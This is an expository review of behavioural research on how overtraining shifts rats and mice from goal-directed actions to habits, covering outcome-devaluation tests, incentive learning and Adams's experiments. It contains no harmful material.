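# Overtraining and the shift from goal-directed to habitual control

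## Goal-directed actions and habits

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets will usually press less after an experimenter makes the pellets repellent to it. A rat with far more practice sometimes keeps pressing at about the same rate, even though it wouldn't eat the pellets if offered them. Psychologists call pressing that depends on wanting the food a goal-directed action, and pressing that continues regardless a habit. Training that continues well after the animal has learned the response, as with the second rat, is called overtraining.

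An animal performs a goal-directed action because it knows that the action produces an outcome and currently wants that outcome. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The finding is odd because the overtrained rat has had the most chances to learn what the lever does, yet it behaves as if it had never learned this. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) point out in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that researchers have also struggled to reproduce the change in people.

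### What the rat learns at the lever

Lever pressing is an example of instrumental learning, in which what an animal does determines what it gets. Reinforcement is the delivery of something, here a pellet, that makes the response before it more frequent. Experimenters usually use the free-operant method, leaving the rat in a small chamber with a lever (a Skinner box) for half an hour or more and counting its presses. The rat can press whenever it likes, but only some presses earn a pellet.

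No light or tone signals when to press the lever, so if anything triggers the response, it must be the chamber itself. Bouton (2021) provides some evidence that it does, reporting in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a lever-pressing habit weakens when the experimenter moves the rat to a different chamber.

Two kinds of association could keep the rat pressing. One is a stimulus-response association, a learned link directly from the chamber to the press. The pellets act as a reinforcer, which strengthens this link but is not part of it, so a rat with only this association would press without any representation of food. The other is a response-outcome association, in which the rat has learned that pressing produces pellets and presses when it wants some. Here the pellets are an outcome and form part of what the rat knows.

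Goal-directed actions and habits look the same during ordinary training, because a rat will press a lever for food whether a response-outcome or a stimulus-response association drives the pressing. The difference shows only when something changes, so experimenters make the food undesirable to the rat away from the lever and then test whether pressing falls. According to Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022), in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, most of this research follows a theory from the 1980s. In this theory, both associations form during training, and the expected and desired outcome drives responding at first, but with repetition the stimulus-response association can take over.

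### Thorndike and Hull against Tolman

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that one of the two associations was enough. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated the law of effect, which holds that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and those followed by discomfort become less so. He illustrated the importance of timing by imagining a cat in four boxes where turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. The cat would learn to escape promptly fastest in the one-second box and would almost certainly never learn to do so in the five-hundred-second box.

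A companion law, the law of exercise, held that repetition itself strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so a mildly satisfying response made often might end up more strongly connected to the situation than a very satisfying one made rarely. Thorndike held that "the laws of exercise and effect account for all learning", and he denied the common belief that the idea of an act's result can by itself bring about the act.

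Clark Hull, at Yale, put the same view into equations. In Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), a response that occurs together with a stimulus, just as some bodily need diminishes, leaves that stimulus with a greater tendency to evoke that response. Habit strength H then grows with the number of reinforcements N roughly as

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

where a is a constant. Each reinforcement closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to 1, so early pellets add a lot and late ones hardly anything. The tendency to respond, E, is a product:

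E = D × V × K × J × H

Here D is drive (such as hunger), V depends on the intensity of the stimulus, K on the weight of food given as reinforcement, and J on how long the food is delayed.

After moderate training, a rat that eats some pellets away from the lever and then falls ill will press less when it returns to the chamber, even if it is as hungry as before and no pellets arrive during the test. Hull's postulates don't predict this. His product of D, V, J, K and H accounts for hunger and the size of the meal, but it has no term for the knowledge that this lever yields this food. The illness leaves D, V, J and H unchanged, and also K, which reflects the weight of the food. The rat should therefore press as before, at least until it earns a pellet and finds it disgusting. Bouton takes the drop in pressing as clear evidence that the food has done more than strengthen a response.

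Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, had long argued that animals learn what leads to what. In the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman*, Ritchie (1964) credits him with being the first to see that purpose and knowledge in animals must be open to experiment, and with showing how vague it was to call every learned association a stimulus-response connection. Ritchie had run maze studies with Tolman, so he was not a neutral judge.

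An experiment from the period, run in Iowa rather than in Tolman's laboratory, illustrates the point. Spence and Lippitt ran rats through a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before every run, so neither was worth much to them. Their only reward was a return to a cage with other rats, whichever arm they had taken. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse. It is hard to see how reward could have strengthened the left turn only in the rats that were later made hungry. The rats seem to have learned where the food and water were, and to have used that knowledge once they were hungry or thirsty.

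Tolman listed too much repetition of a single path among the conditions that narrow a rat's "map" of its surroundings. That comes close to the later finding about overtraining, although Tolman was asking whether a rat could find a new route, not whether it still wanted the food.

The dispute was probably narrower than it looks in hindsight. Tolman has a reputation for breaking with behaviourism, the school that explained conduct through observable behaviour, but Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that he was continuing an argument among behaviourists. Neither side's theory turned out to explain all behaviour. Response-outcome learning now explains why a rat stops working for food that has been made unappealing. The law of effect can't explain this, but it is still used as a theory of how habits form.

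### Belief and desire

An experimenter can test whether a rat acts for food by checking two conditions, which Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, traces to the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson. The belief condition requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire condition requires evidence that it wants the outcome. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine built their account of goal-directed action on the same conditions, and *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (2014) follows them in requiring the animal to combine the belief and the desire. A rat might know what the lever does and want pellets, but still fail to use that knowledge to get them.

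If lever pressing depends on a rat's desire for pellets, it should fall when the pellets lose their value, for instance because the rat has just eaten its fill of them. If it depends on the rat's belief that the lever produces pellets, it should fall when the lever stops producing them or, in the harsher version in *The three principles of action* (2013), when each press holds back food that would otherwise have come. A rat pressing out of habit should carry on through either change. In practice, animals usually press less rather than stop completely.

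The belief condition is the easier one to underrate. A chamber that a rat associates with food can excite it into pressing a lever. If the food is then made unappealing, that excitement might fade and the rat might press less. This drop would look like evidence of a goal even if the rat had no idea that pressing caused anything. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, therefore also require that the effect of changing the food's value depend on the relation between the action and its outcome.

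In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine argue that hunger does not directly control goal-directed lever pressing. When a rat's hunger changes, it has to learn what the food is worth to it in the new state by experiencing the food in that state, a process they call incentive learning. Until then, a rat that is no longer hungry may press for food it would no longer enjoy, not out of habit but because its estimate of the food's value is out of date.

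Belief and desire here are whatever makes behaviour change in the right way when the facts or the values change, so this account doesn't require a view on what rats experience. Hommel thinks that even this includes more theory than necessary.

Habit, by contrast, is usually defined negatively, as responding that fails these tests. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, accept the tests as a way to identify goal-directed action but warn that showing an action to be a habit is not straightforward. A rat can fail the tests for reasons other than habit. Watson and colleagues mention confusion, associations the animal has not yet learned, and exploration of other responses once it notices that the food has stopped. A stimulus-response association would produce persistent pressing, but the pressing is not direct evidence of one.

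### Speed, skill, repetition and awareness

Watson and colleagues counted more than 7,000 papers in a single year with "habit" in the abstract, but those papers use the word in different senses. Health psychologists ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, while researchers who study skilled performance often measure how fast people carry it out. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition in cognitive neuroscience, an automatic behaviour that is triggered by stimuli and not driven by a representation of a current goal. This is close to the sense used in research with rats. The other measures capture features that often accompany habits and are easy to mistake for habits themselves.

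Extensive practice does not always turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, the only time when pressing could earn pellets. The rats learned to press some 30 to 40 times a minute while the tone was on and at most about 10 times a minute when it was off. Some had 4 sessions of training, some 22 and some 66. The experimenters then paired the pellets with illness and tested the rats without food. Every group pressed less, so even the rats with the most training were still working for the food. By the end of 66 sessions, a rat had earned a pellet for about 1,054 responses, while free-operant training can produce a habit after about 360.

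So the definition of a habit does not depend on how many times a response has been repeated. Experiments are needed to find out whether, and under what conditions, repetition tends to cause habits. This would not be an empirical question if "habit" just meant "something done many times".

Skill is also distinct from habit. A good typist's fingers move faster than deliberate thought could direct them, but the typist still stops typing a letter on hearing that nobody needs it. Awareness doesn't reliably separate habits from goal-directed actions either. People sometimes watch themselves flick a light switch during a power cut, knowing it will do nothing, and they can also pursue something they want while thinking about something else. Bouton suspects that actions become habits when the animal pays less attention to them, but this is a hypothesis about how habits form, not part of the definition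 of a habit.

### What a stored response saves and what it costs

The benefits of a habit usually outweigh its drawbacks, even though an overtrained rat will work for something it would refuse to eat. To choose an action by its outcome, an animal has to recall what the action leads to, judge what that is currently worth, and perhaps do the same for the alternatives. To produce a stored response, it only has to recognise the situation. According to Bouton, habits are useful because they leave working memory free for other things, and *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (2025) gives the examples of tying shoelaces and changing gear. A stored response may also be ready sooner. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which heavily practised people fell back on an old, now incorrect response more than lightly practised people did, but only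 when they had very little time to prepare.

Relying on habit does no harm as long as the lever works and the food is good, because a habitual rat and a goal-directed one do the same thing. Long training may even be fair evidence that these conditions will last. Habits can cause errors when conditions change, as when a driver used to a manual gearbox first drives an automatic. They can also cause errors when only the goal changes. Watson and colleagues describe someone who means to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work but drives straight to the office. Some researchers think that the same rigidity contributes to drug dependence and compulsions, though others dispute it.

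A habit can be corrected, but only slowly. Under the law of effect, the connection between a stimulus and a response weakens when the response has a bad result. A rat relying only on that connection must therefore press the lever and get a pellet it now finds disgusting before it becomes slightly less likely to press again. A rat that knows the lever produces these pellets, and has learned that they now disgust it, can hold back from the start.

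## How the outcome-devaluation test works

The outcome-devaluation test measures whether a rat holds back in this way before it has earned any of the food it now dislikes. Most of the steps are there to rule out other explanations of the result.

### From training to the extinction test

In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) put 20 rats through the full procedure. The rats were slightly underweight, so food motivated them. At first every lever press earned a sucrose pellet. Later a press earned a pellet only after an unpredictable interval, which averaged 15 seconds and then 30. They then split the rats into two groups with matching press rates, so that a difference at the end would not reflect a difference at the start.

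The experimenters then devalued the pellets. On each of three days, they put each rat in an empty cage in another room, let it eat pellets for half an hour, and immediately injected it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The control rats got a harmless salt solution instead. By the third day, the lithium rats were eating far fewer pellets than the controls. The cage had no lever, so a rat could learn that the pellets made it ill but not that pressing did. Punishment for pressing therefore can't explain a later drop in pressing.

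Giving the control group salt solution instead of lithium chloride doesn't rule out effects of the illness itself, as Turner and Balleine acknowledge, because only one group has been sick. The design Bouton describes avoids this problem by giving both groups the same pellets and the same lithium chloride. The paired group falls ill right after eating, while the unpaired group gets the food and the illness on separate days. If only the paired rats press less, neither the illness itself nor the days of free pellets can be the reason.

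Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a stricter control. Their rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got a second food for free. The experimenters then made one group averse to the earned food and the other averse to the free food. In one of their two experiments, the two foods had alternated within every session, so the chamber was paired equally with both. The rats averse to the earned food still pressed less than the other group. If the aversion had only made the chamber less exciting, both groups would have slowed, so the difference must come from which food pressing had earned.

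The other common way to devalue a food is to let the animal eat its fill of it. A full rat might press less for any food, so experimenters compare two days, one when the animal has filled up on the food it earns and one when it has filled up on something else. The effect wears off, so each animal can be its own control. In a typical version, described in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice spent 45 minutes before the test drinking a nutritional shake, either in the flavour they had been earning or in a different one. Half the mice had the earned flavour on the first day and half on the second, and the experimenters checked that the mice drank similar amounts on both days. However, Watson and colleagues suspect that feeding an animal just before the test changes its situation enough to restore goal-directed control, which would hide a habit.

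During the test, pressing the lever earns nothing. If it earned pellets, even a habitual rat would gradually learn to press less, which would look like goal-directed control. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier. In Turner and Balleine's extinction test, the lithium rats pressed about as much as the controls, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of habit.

That reading depends on the lithium chloride having given the rats an aversion to the pellets. The fall in eating is one check. As another, the experimenters let presses earn pellets again, in what others call a reacquisition test. The lithium rats now pressed less than the controls throughout the session, except before the first pellet, and ate fewer of the pellets they earned. The aversion had clearly survived the move from the cage to the chamber, though this doesn't prove that the rats had it in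 mind before they tasted a pellet. Adams and Dickinson instead used a reacquisition test to confirm that their two groups had aversions of similar strength.

### Two actions and two outcomes

In a more informative version of the test, the experimenter trains each rat on two actions, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sucrose solution, and then devalues only one of the rewards. Illness, fullness and the general appeal of the chamber should affect both actions alike. If the rat cuts back only on the action that earned the devalued reward, it must know which action earns which reward.

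Training rats on two actions with different outcomes probably gives the cleanest evidence of goal-directed action, but it is a poor way to look for habits. Watson and colleagues note that these rats rarely become insensitive to devaluation, even after long training.

### A worked example

The four rats below are invented. Figures are in presses per minute. Each rat took the extinction test twice, once after filling up on a different food (valued) and once after filling up on the pellets it had been earning (devalued).

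| Rat | Last training session | Valued test | Devalued test | Difference | Devaluation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.48 |
| C | 60 | 36 | 28 | 8 | 0.44 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

The index here is

devalued rate ÷ (devalued rate + valued rate)

so 0.5 means that devaluation had no effect and 0 means that the rat stopped completely. Rat A scores 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.25 and is sensitive to devaluation. Rat B scores 11 ÷ (11 + 12) = 0.48 and is insensitive, or very nearly. Comparing B's pressing before and after devaluation would give the wrong answer, because it fell from 20 to 11. But B pressed only 12 times a minute even when it still wanted the pellets. Almost all of its decline came from the lack of reward.

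Simple subtraction can mislead because the difference score depends partly on how fast a rat presses overall. Rats A and C have the same difference score, 8 presses a minute, although A cut its pressing by two thirds and C by less than a quarter. Rat D cut back by the same proportion as A, but it presses so slowly that its difference score is close to B's. Many human studies use a difference score of this kind, and Watson and colleagues recommend normalising it so that it doesn't just track how much a subject responds in general. The index, however, is sensitive to small changes when a rat presses slowly. One extra press a minute on the devalued day would move D from 0.25 to 0.40, but A only to 0.29.

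Differences in baseline can also mislead in the lithium design, which compares groups. Suppose the paired rats pressed 30 times a minute in training and the unpaired rats 20, and both groups press 12 times a minute at test. The paired rats have dropped to 40 per cent of their baseline and the unpaired rats only to 60 per cent, but the equal raw rates would look like habit. Turner and Balleine used percentages of baseline in their second experiment for this reason, even though their groups had not differed significantly in training.

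Researchers must choose a cut-off to classify rats as sensitive or insensitive to devaluation based on an index. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019) classified rats with a devaluation ratio above 0.45 as insensitive. By that standard, B would be insensitive and C sensitive, though their ratios differ by only 0.04.

### Incentive learning

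A rat can also fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the food has lost its value. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, showed this by varying rats' thirst. Before any lever training, 32 rats drank a flavoured sugary solution three times, half of them while thirsty and half after free access to water. While thirsty, all of them then learned to press a lever for the solution. After four sessions, the experimenters gave half of each group free access to water and ran an extinction test.

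Removing thirst did little by itself to reduce pressing. Rats that were no longer thirsty, and had previously drunk the solution in that state, pressed at 40 per cent of their final training level. Rats that were no longer thirsty but had only drunk the solution while thirsty pressed at 107 per cent, if anything more than the rats that were still thirsty (53 and 66 per cent). Once the solution was available again, both groups of watered rats pressed less, relative to training, than the thirsty rats. The solution was therefore worth less to both watered groups, but the inexperienced rats had to taste it when they weren't thirsty to learn this.

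On the extinction test alone, the rats at 107 per cent would appear habitual after just four sessions of lever training. In a further experiment, in which a lever and a chain earned different solutions, Lopez and colleagues found that rats specifically reduced the action whose solution they had drunk when not thirsty. The rats had evidently learned the value of a particular outcome and applied it through their knowledge of which action produced it. The same holds when thirst increases. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) found that making rats thirstier raised their responding only if they had already experienced the reward when very thirsty.

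Illness may work similarly. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier studies in which a single bout of illness after sucrose did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sucrose again. Most laboratories pair food with illness over several days, so the rats taste the food again during the pairings. But Rescorla found that one pairing was enough without a second taste in rats that had a lever and a chain.

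Balleine and colleagues think the results conflict because the actions differed in how close they were to the food. In their earlier studies, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the food tray. After devaluation, panel pushing fell at once but lever pressing did not. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the food. To test their explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose. After the sucrose was paired once with illness, the rats did less of the second action but not the first. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second. Whether a rat's behavior looks habitual can therefore depend on whether the food tray is behind a panel.

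### Changing what the lever does

Two other tests change the effect of pressing instead of the value of the food. In contingency degradation, the experimenter keeps rewarding presses but also gives free pellets. If a press has a 5 per cent chance of bringing a pellet, and so does each second without a press, pressing gains the rat nothing, and a rat that tracks the consequences should slow down. When two actions earn different outcomes, giving one outcome for free should slow only the action that earns it. In an omission test, pellets arrive by themselves and each press delays or cancels the next one, so the rat does best by not pressing.

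The rat usually keeps receiving pellets in these tests, so it can learn as it goes. It has to notice the change and then adjust. It may fail for reasons other than habit. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* (Schreiner, Renteria and Gremel, 2020), the rat may be unable to remember its own recent actions or to relate them in time to the outcomes.

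The three tests can disagree because they measure different things. A rat can know what the lever does but misjudge what the food is worth, or the reverse. Schreiner and colleagues describe an experiment in which devaluing the food did not affect how well rats adjusted to omission. They also cite work in which damage to the insular cortex, a brain region involved in taste, left rats sensitive to degradation but not to devaluation. Adolescent rats were sensitive to devaluation but not to degradation. The two contingency tests can also disagree with each other. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex adjusted to omission but not to free pellets. Most laboratories run only one of the three tests, so in cases like these their conclusion would depend on which one they chose.

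### Inferring a habit from no effect

The main weakness of the devaluation test is that pressing can fail to drop for many reasons besides habit. A selective drop, however, is good evidence that the rat was working for the food.

Responding may look habitual because the devaluation failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues this about studies of people, and reports more habit-like responding among participants for whom devaluation worked less well. In rats the failure could be subtler than a weak aversion. Turner and Balleine point out that illness may spoil the taste of a pellet while the rat presses the lever because pellets relieve hunger. The rat would then be pursuing a feature of the food that had not been devalued. A rat may also have only a vague idea of what the lever produces, or an outdated idea of the outcome's value, as the watered rats at 107 per cent did.

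Small samples also make non-significant results hard to interpret. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026) found no significant drop in pressing in 20 ordinary mice (p = 0.17) and took this as consistent with habitual control. In 15 mice of the BTBR strain, the drop was significant (p = 0.032), which the paper took as a sign of impaired habit formation. But a p-value of 0.17 means only that data like these would not be very surprising if devaluation had no effect, which isn't evidence that it had none. When the mice were split by sex, the ordinary females and the BTBR males both had p = 0.25, so if a non-significant result indicated habit, both groups would have to be called habitual.

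A floor in responding can also hide an effect, because an animal that barely presses has little room to press less. Turner and Balleine checked for this in their second experiment by confirming that even the lower press rates during the signals stayed above the rate between signals. Extinction eventually pushes every animal's responding towards the floor. Watson and colleagues note that the gap between valued and devalued responding is often widest early in the test, so analysing the first few minutes favours a finding of goal-directed action and analysing the whole session favours a finding of habit. They want researchers to publish the full response curves. They also suggest Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect. That would help with small samples, but no statistical method can show whether a rat keeps pressing out of habit or because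 it still likes the pellets.

### Positive signs of habit

Watson and colleagues therefore want tests that give positive evidence of a habit, rather than relying only on a failure to adjust behaviour. They suggest measuring the speed, efficiency and consistency of movement. In one maze study they describe, rats with extended training kept running to a food that experimenters had made aversive, and they also ran faster and turned their heads less at the choice point. Other proposals are less convincing. In one experiment, rats had to press a "seeking" lever to get access to a "taking" lever. Over ten weeks, they increasingly chose the seeking lever when both were available, although only the taking lever delivered food. The experimenters called this a positive test for habit, but Watson and colleagues reply that the rats may have been deliberately following the sequence they knew.

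Watson and colleagues recommend training rats with a distinct signal for each response and the same outcome for all responses. This makes it easy for the rats to link a signal to a response, but harder to learn which response earns which outcome. Turner and Balleine trained rats this way, using two levers that delivered the same pellets, each during its own combination of light and sound. In the extinction test, the rats pressed the lever that matched the signal, whether or not they now had an aversion to the pellets. Since both levers had earned the same food, the rats could not have used a link from food to response to choose between them.

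This is better evidence of habit than insensitivity to devaluation alone, but it still depends on a null result, the absence of a devaluation effect. In the second experiment, rats also favoured the matching lever under a signal where devaluation did reduce their pressing, so control by a signal is compatible with pursuing a goal.

Schreiner and colleagues object to classifying a whole behaviour as either goal-directed or habitual. They argue that the two processes run in parallel, so a single label hides which part has changed. One study they discuss found that earlier exposure to cocaine left rats' sensitivity to devaluation unchanged but increased their sensitivity to contingency degradation. Either label would obscure that result. They would rather researchers report what was manipulated and what happened, but they keep the two concepts, partly because training length and reward schedule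 often shift both kinds of sensitivity together.

A single session can contain both goal-directed and habitual responding. Watson and colleagues describe rats whose overall press rate fell after devaluation, as expected of a goal-directed action. The fall came from presses that the rats did not follow with a visit to the food tray, while presses followed immediately by a visit continued as before.

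## Evidence that longer training makes rodents insensitive

In 1980 Christopher Adams, a Cambridge psychologist, published a devaluation experiment in which rats showed no sign of working for the food. Rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed the lever as much in extinction as rats without one, and pressed less only when the lever earned pellets again. A year later, Adams and Dickinson found that devaluation did reduce pressing in extinction, a result that became standard evidence of goal-directed action.

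The rats in the two studies had trained differently, as Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. The 1980 rats had one session in which every press earned a pellet, then four half-hour sessions on an interval schedule that rewarded the first press after an unpredictable time averaging 60 seconds. The 1981 rats earned 50 pellets at one per press, then 50 more on a ratio schedule that rewarded them after an unpredictable number of presses averaging nine. Perhaps the 1980 rats had trained for too long, or interval schedules produce habits sooner. Adams tested the first possibility.

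### From 100 pellets to 500

In the best-known of his 1982 experiments, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, at one pellet per press. He then gave half of each group free pellets in the chamber, followed by lithium chloride. The other half spent time in the chamber without pellets and got salt solution.

After 100 pellets, the rats with an aversion pressed less in extinction than their controls, but after 500 they pressed about as much. When the lever earned pellets again, the rats with an aversion pressed less than their controls at both levels of training. This check on the aversion was especially important because the long-trained rats had eaten far more pellets before falling ill, and animals are generally slower to develop an aversion to a familiar food. The controls were cruder than those of 1981, since they had neither the free pellets nor the illness. But that was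 true at both levels of training, so it doesn't explain why only the short-trained rats pressed less than their controls in extinction.

Since every press earned a pellet, the rats with more pellets had also pressed more. To separate the effects of pellets and presses, Adams had other rats earn 50 pellets for one press each and another 50 for an average of nine presses each. They made about 500 presses, like the long-trained rats, but earned only 100 pellets, like the short-trained ones. The rats that did this in two days still pressed less after devaluation, but the rats that took ten days did not. So rats can form a habit after only 100 pellets, but they don't always form one after 500 presses.

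Adams's third experiment gave one group of rats extra pellets without extra pressing. All the rats first earned 50 pellets at one per press. A short-training group then earned 50 more in one session, at an average of ten presses per pellet. A long-training group had nine such sessions and finished with 500 pellets. The third group received free pellets in nine sessions with the lever withdrawn, matched to what the long-training group was earning, and then made 500 presses on the same schedule as the others. Devaluation reduced pressing in the short-training group but not in the other two, although the free-pellet rats had pressed no more than the short-training rats.

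Nelson infers that the loss of sensitivity comes partly from exposure to the reward, not just from repeating the response. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice makes habits, because the rats given free pellets had no extra practice.

### Later experiments with rats

Nelson cites later studies in support of Adams, including a 1995 paper by Dickinson and colleagues, who changed the rats' hunger instead of making them ill. As in earlier work on incentive learning, rats that were no longer hungry pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry. After longer training, even that experience made no difference in extinction. In a second experiment, the researchers traced the change to how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry rather than how much they had worked for them, which fits Adams's result with free pellets.

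In a third experiment, however, overtrained rats pressed less after the experimenters gave them more chances to eat the pellets when they weren't hungry. If a stimulus-response association had fully taken over, this extra experience shouldn't have mattered. After eating so many pellets while hungry, the rats may simply have needed more evidence that the pellets were now worth less to them. That explanation works less well when illness has already made rats refuse the food, but some apparent habits could reflect the rats' slowness to learn the food's new value.

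Peter Holland reported in 2004 that longer training made rats' lever pressing less sensitive to devaluation and more responsive to a signal for food. According to *Triggering Avoidance*, a study of people, Holland interpreted this as stimulus-response associations gradually overcoming and weakening the representation of the reward. The stronger effect of the signal is useful evidence because it is a difference that appears with training, not just a failure to find one. But the signal might increase pressing by exciting the rat, so its effect isn't direct evidence of a stimulus-response association either.

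Long training can also make rats slower to react when pressing becomes counterproductive. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues let rats earn either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then added free sucrose at unpredictable times, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one lever delayed it. Pressing either lever still earned pellets. The rats that had earned 120 pellets per lever cut back on the lever that delayed the sucrose, while those that had earned 360 pressed both about equally.

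Nelson also compared moderate with extensive training, on interval and ratio schedules, and found that habits developed as the rats' press rates became stable. When Nelson then changed the schedule or the size of the reward, extensively trained rats were sensitive to devaluation again. This suggests that the loss of sensitivity doesn't depend only on the amount of training.

### Two days or seven

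*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) tests training length more cleanly than most studies, because both groups trained on the same schedules. The experimenters held the mice's heads still for later brain imaging. The mice first had hour-long sessions in which every press earned a sip of a nutritional shake, until they had pressed 50 times in a session on two days in a row. They then trained for one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds. Finally, one group trained for two days and the other for seven on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds.

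Twenty-seven mice took the devaluation test. Those with two days on the final schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning than after filling up on the other flavour (p < 0.0001). Those with seven days showed no significant difference (p = 0.63). A direct comparison showed that the effect of devaluation differed between the groups (p < 0.0001). This is better evidence than a significant drop in one group and a non-significant one in the other, which can happen even when the two drops are nearly the same size.

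An hour-long omission test gave a consistent result. The seven-day mice pressed more and so got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without reward.

The "two days" and "seven days" groups overlapped in total training because mice took between 3 and 12 days to reach the first criterion. A slow learner in the short-training group could have had 15 days of training, and a fast learner in the long-training group only 11. Total training averaged about 8 days in the short-training group and 13 in the long-training group. Long-trained control mice were again insensitive in the paper's second experiment, on the brain, but the 27 mice already include that experiment's control animals, so this is not an independent replication.

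### Two levers and two drinks

In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, Bar Or and Klavir (2021) report a test of overtraining in mice with two actions and two rewards. The test is demanding because animals trained this way usually stay sensitive to devaluation. The researchers trained 23 male mice to press one lever in response to one tone and another lever in response to a different tone. Each lever earned a different sweet drink. Fifteen mice stopped training soon after learning the task, which took 13 days on average. The other eight needed about 15 days to learn it and then trained for another 12.

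Bar Or and Klavir paired one drink with lithium chloride and the other with salt solution, until the mice drank little of the first. In the unrewarded test, the short-trained mice pressed less on the lever for the devalued drink, but the long-trained mice showed no such selective drop. Both groups licked less at the spout for the devalued drink than at the other one, so the long-trained mice still remembered which drink had made them ill and where it came from.

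The levers then earned drinks again for five days. By the fourth day, the short-trained mice clearly favoured the lever for the drink they still liked. Over the five days, the long-trained mice showed no significant preference, although they still licked less of the devalued drink. This insensitivity goes beyond what Adams saw, since his overtrained rats pressed less once the pellets came back. Under the law of effect, a few days of earning a devalued drink should have weakened the habit.

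The comparison is limited because the long-trained group was small and pressed less overall, which left less room for a further drop. The task may also have made habits easier to form. A tone and a light marked the correct lever on every trial, and a wrong press ended the trial, so a mouse could do well by following the signals without thinking about the drinks. *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control* describes a similar task for rats. A 2-second or an 8-second duration indicated which of two levers to press, with one lever earning grain and the other sucrose. Overtraining again reduced sensitivity to devaluation, although the effect of devaluation also depended on which duration the rats had just experienced. So having two rewards doesn't always protect an animal from habit, at least when a signal indicates the correct response.

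### Overtrained rats that still worked for food

Some rats stay goal-directed even after extended training. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported that, in rats with several responses available, devaluation reduced a heavily practised response as much as a moderately practised one. Three years later they found that extra training could make a response more sensitive to devaluation.

Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, tested the second possibility, that goal-directed control becomes stronger over time. This is plausible because every rewarded press is another chance to learn what the lever does. They also suspected that the increase would depend on how closely presses and rewards went together in time.

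Researchers trained rats on fixed ratio schedules, which reward a press after a set number of presses, and on random ratio schedules, which vary that number. Early in training, presses and rewards were closer together for one group than the other, but both groups ended up equally goal-directed. Their sensitivity to devaluation appeared to increase with training. In further work, Garr and colleagues rewarded every press over extended training. The rats still pressed less for a devalued food, whether they had eaten their fill of it or it had been paired with illness.

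This conflicts with Adams, whose rats also earned a pellet for every press and were insensitive after 500 presses. Adams used no interval schedule in his 1982 experiments, so it isn't enough to say that ratio schedules protect against habit and interval schedules don't. Either some other detail of the training matters or at least one of the results is unreliable.

### Sessions, presses and rewards

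"More training" can mean more sessions, more presses or more rewards. These usually increase together, but Adams's second and third experiments separated them. The press counts below are approximate and calculated from the schedules.

| Group in Adams (1982) | Days or sessions | Presses | Pellets earned | Pressed less after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, two days | 2 | 500 | 100 | Yes |
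| Second experiment, ten days | 10 | 500 | 100 | No |
| Third experiment, short training | 2 | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| Third experiment, long training | 10 | 4,550 | 500 | No |
| Third experiment, free pellets | 11 | 550 | 100, plus about 450 free | No |

The number of presses predicts the results badly, since groups with about 500 presses appear in both the "yes" and "no" rows, and the number of pellets earned does no better. Counting free pellets as well makes the last row fit, but not the second, where rats became insensitive after only 100 pellets. Only the number of sessions separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows. The free-pellet group, which researchers often cite as evidence that exposure to the reward matters, had also spent nine extra sessions in the chamber.

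The number of sessions is not a good way to compare training across laboratories, though. Bouton's rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions. Bar Or and Klavir's short-trained mice had about as many days of training as the long-trained head-fixed mice, roughly 13, but only the head-fixed mice were insensitive. The training days themselves differed, since the head-fixed mice could earn up to about two rewards a minute on their final schedule, while Bar Or and Klavir's mice had to wait at least a minute between rewards.

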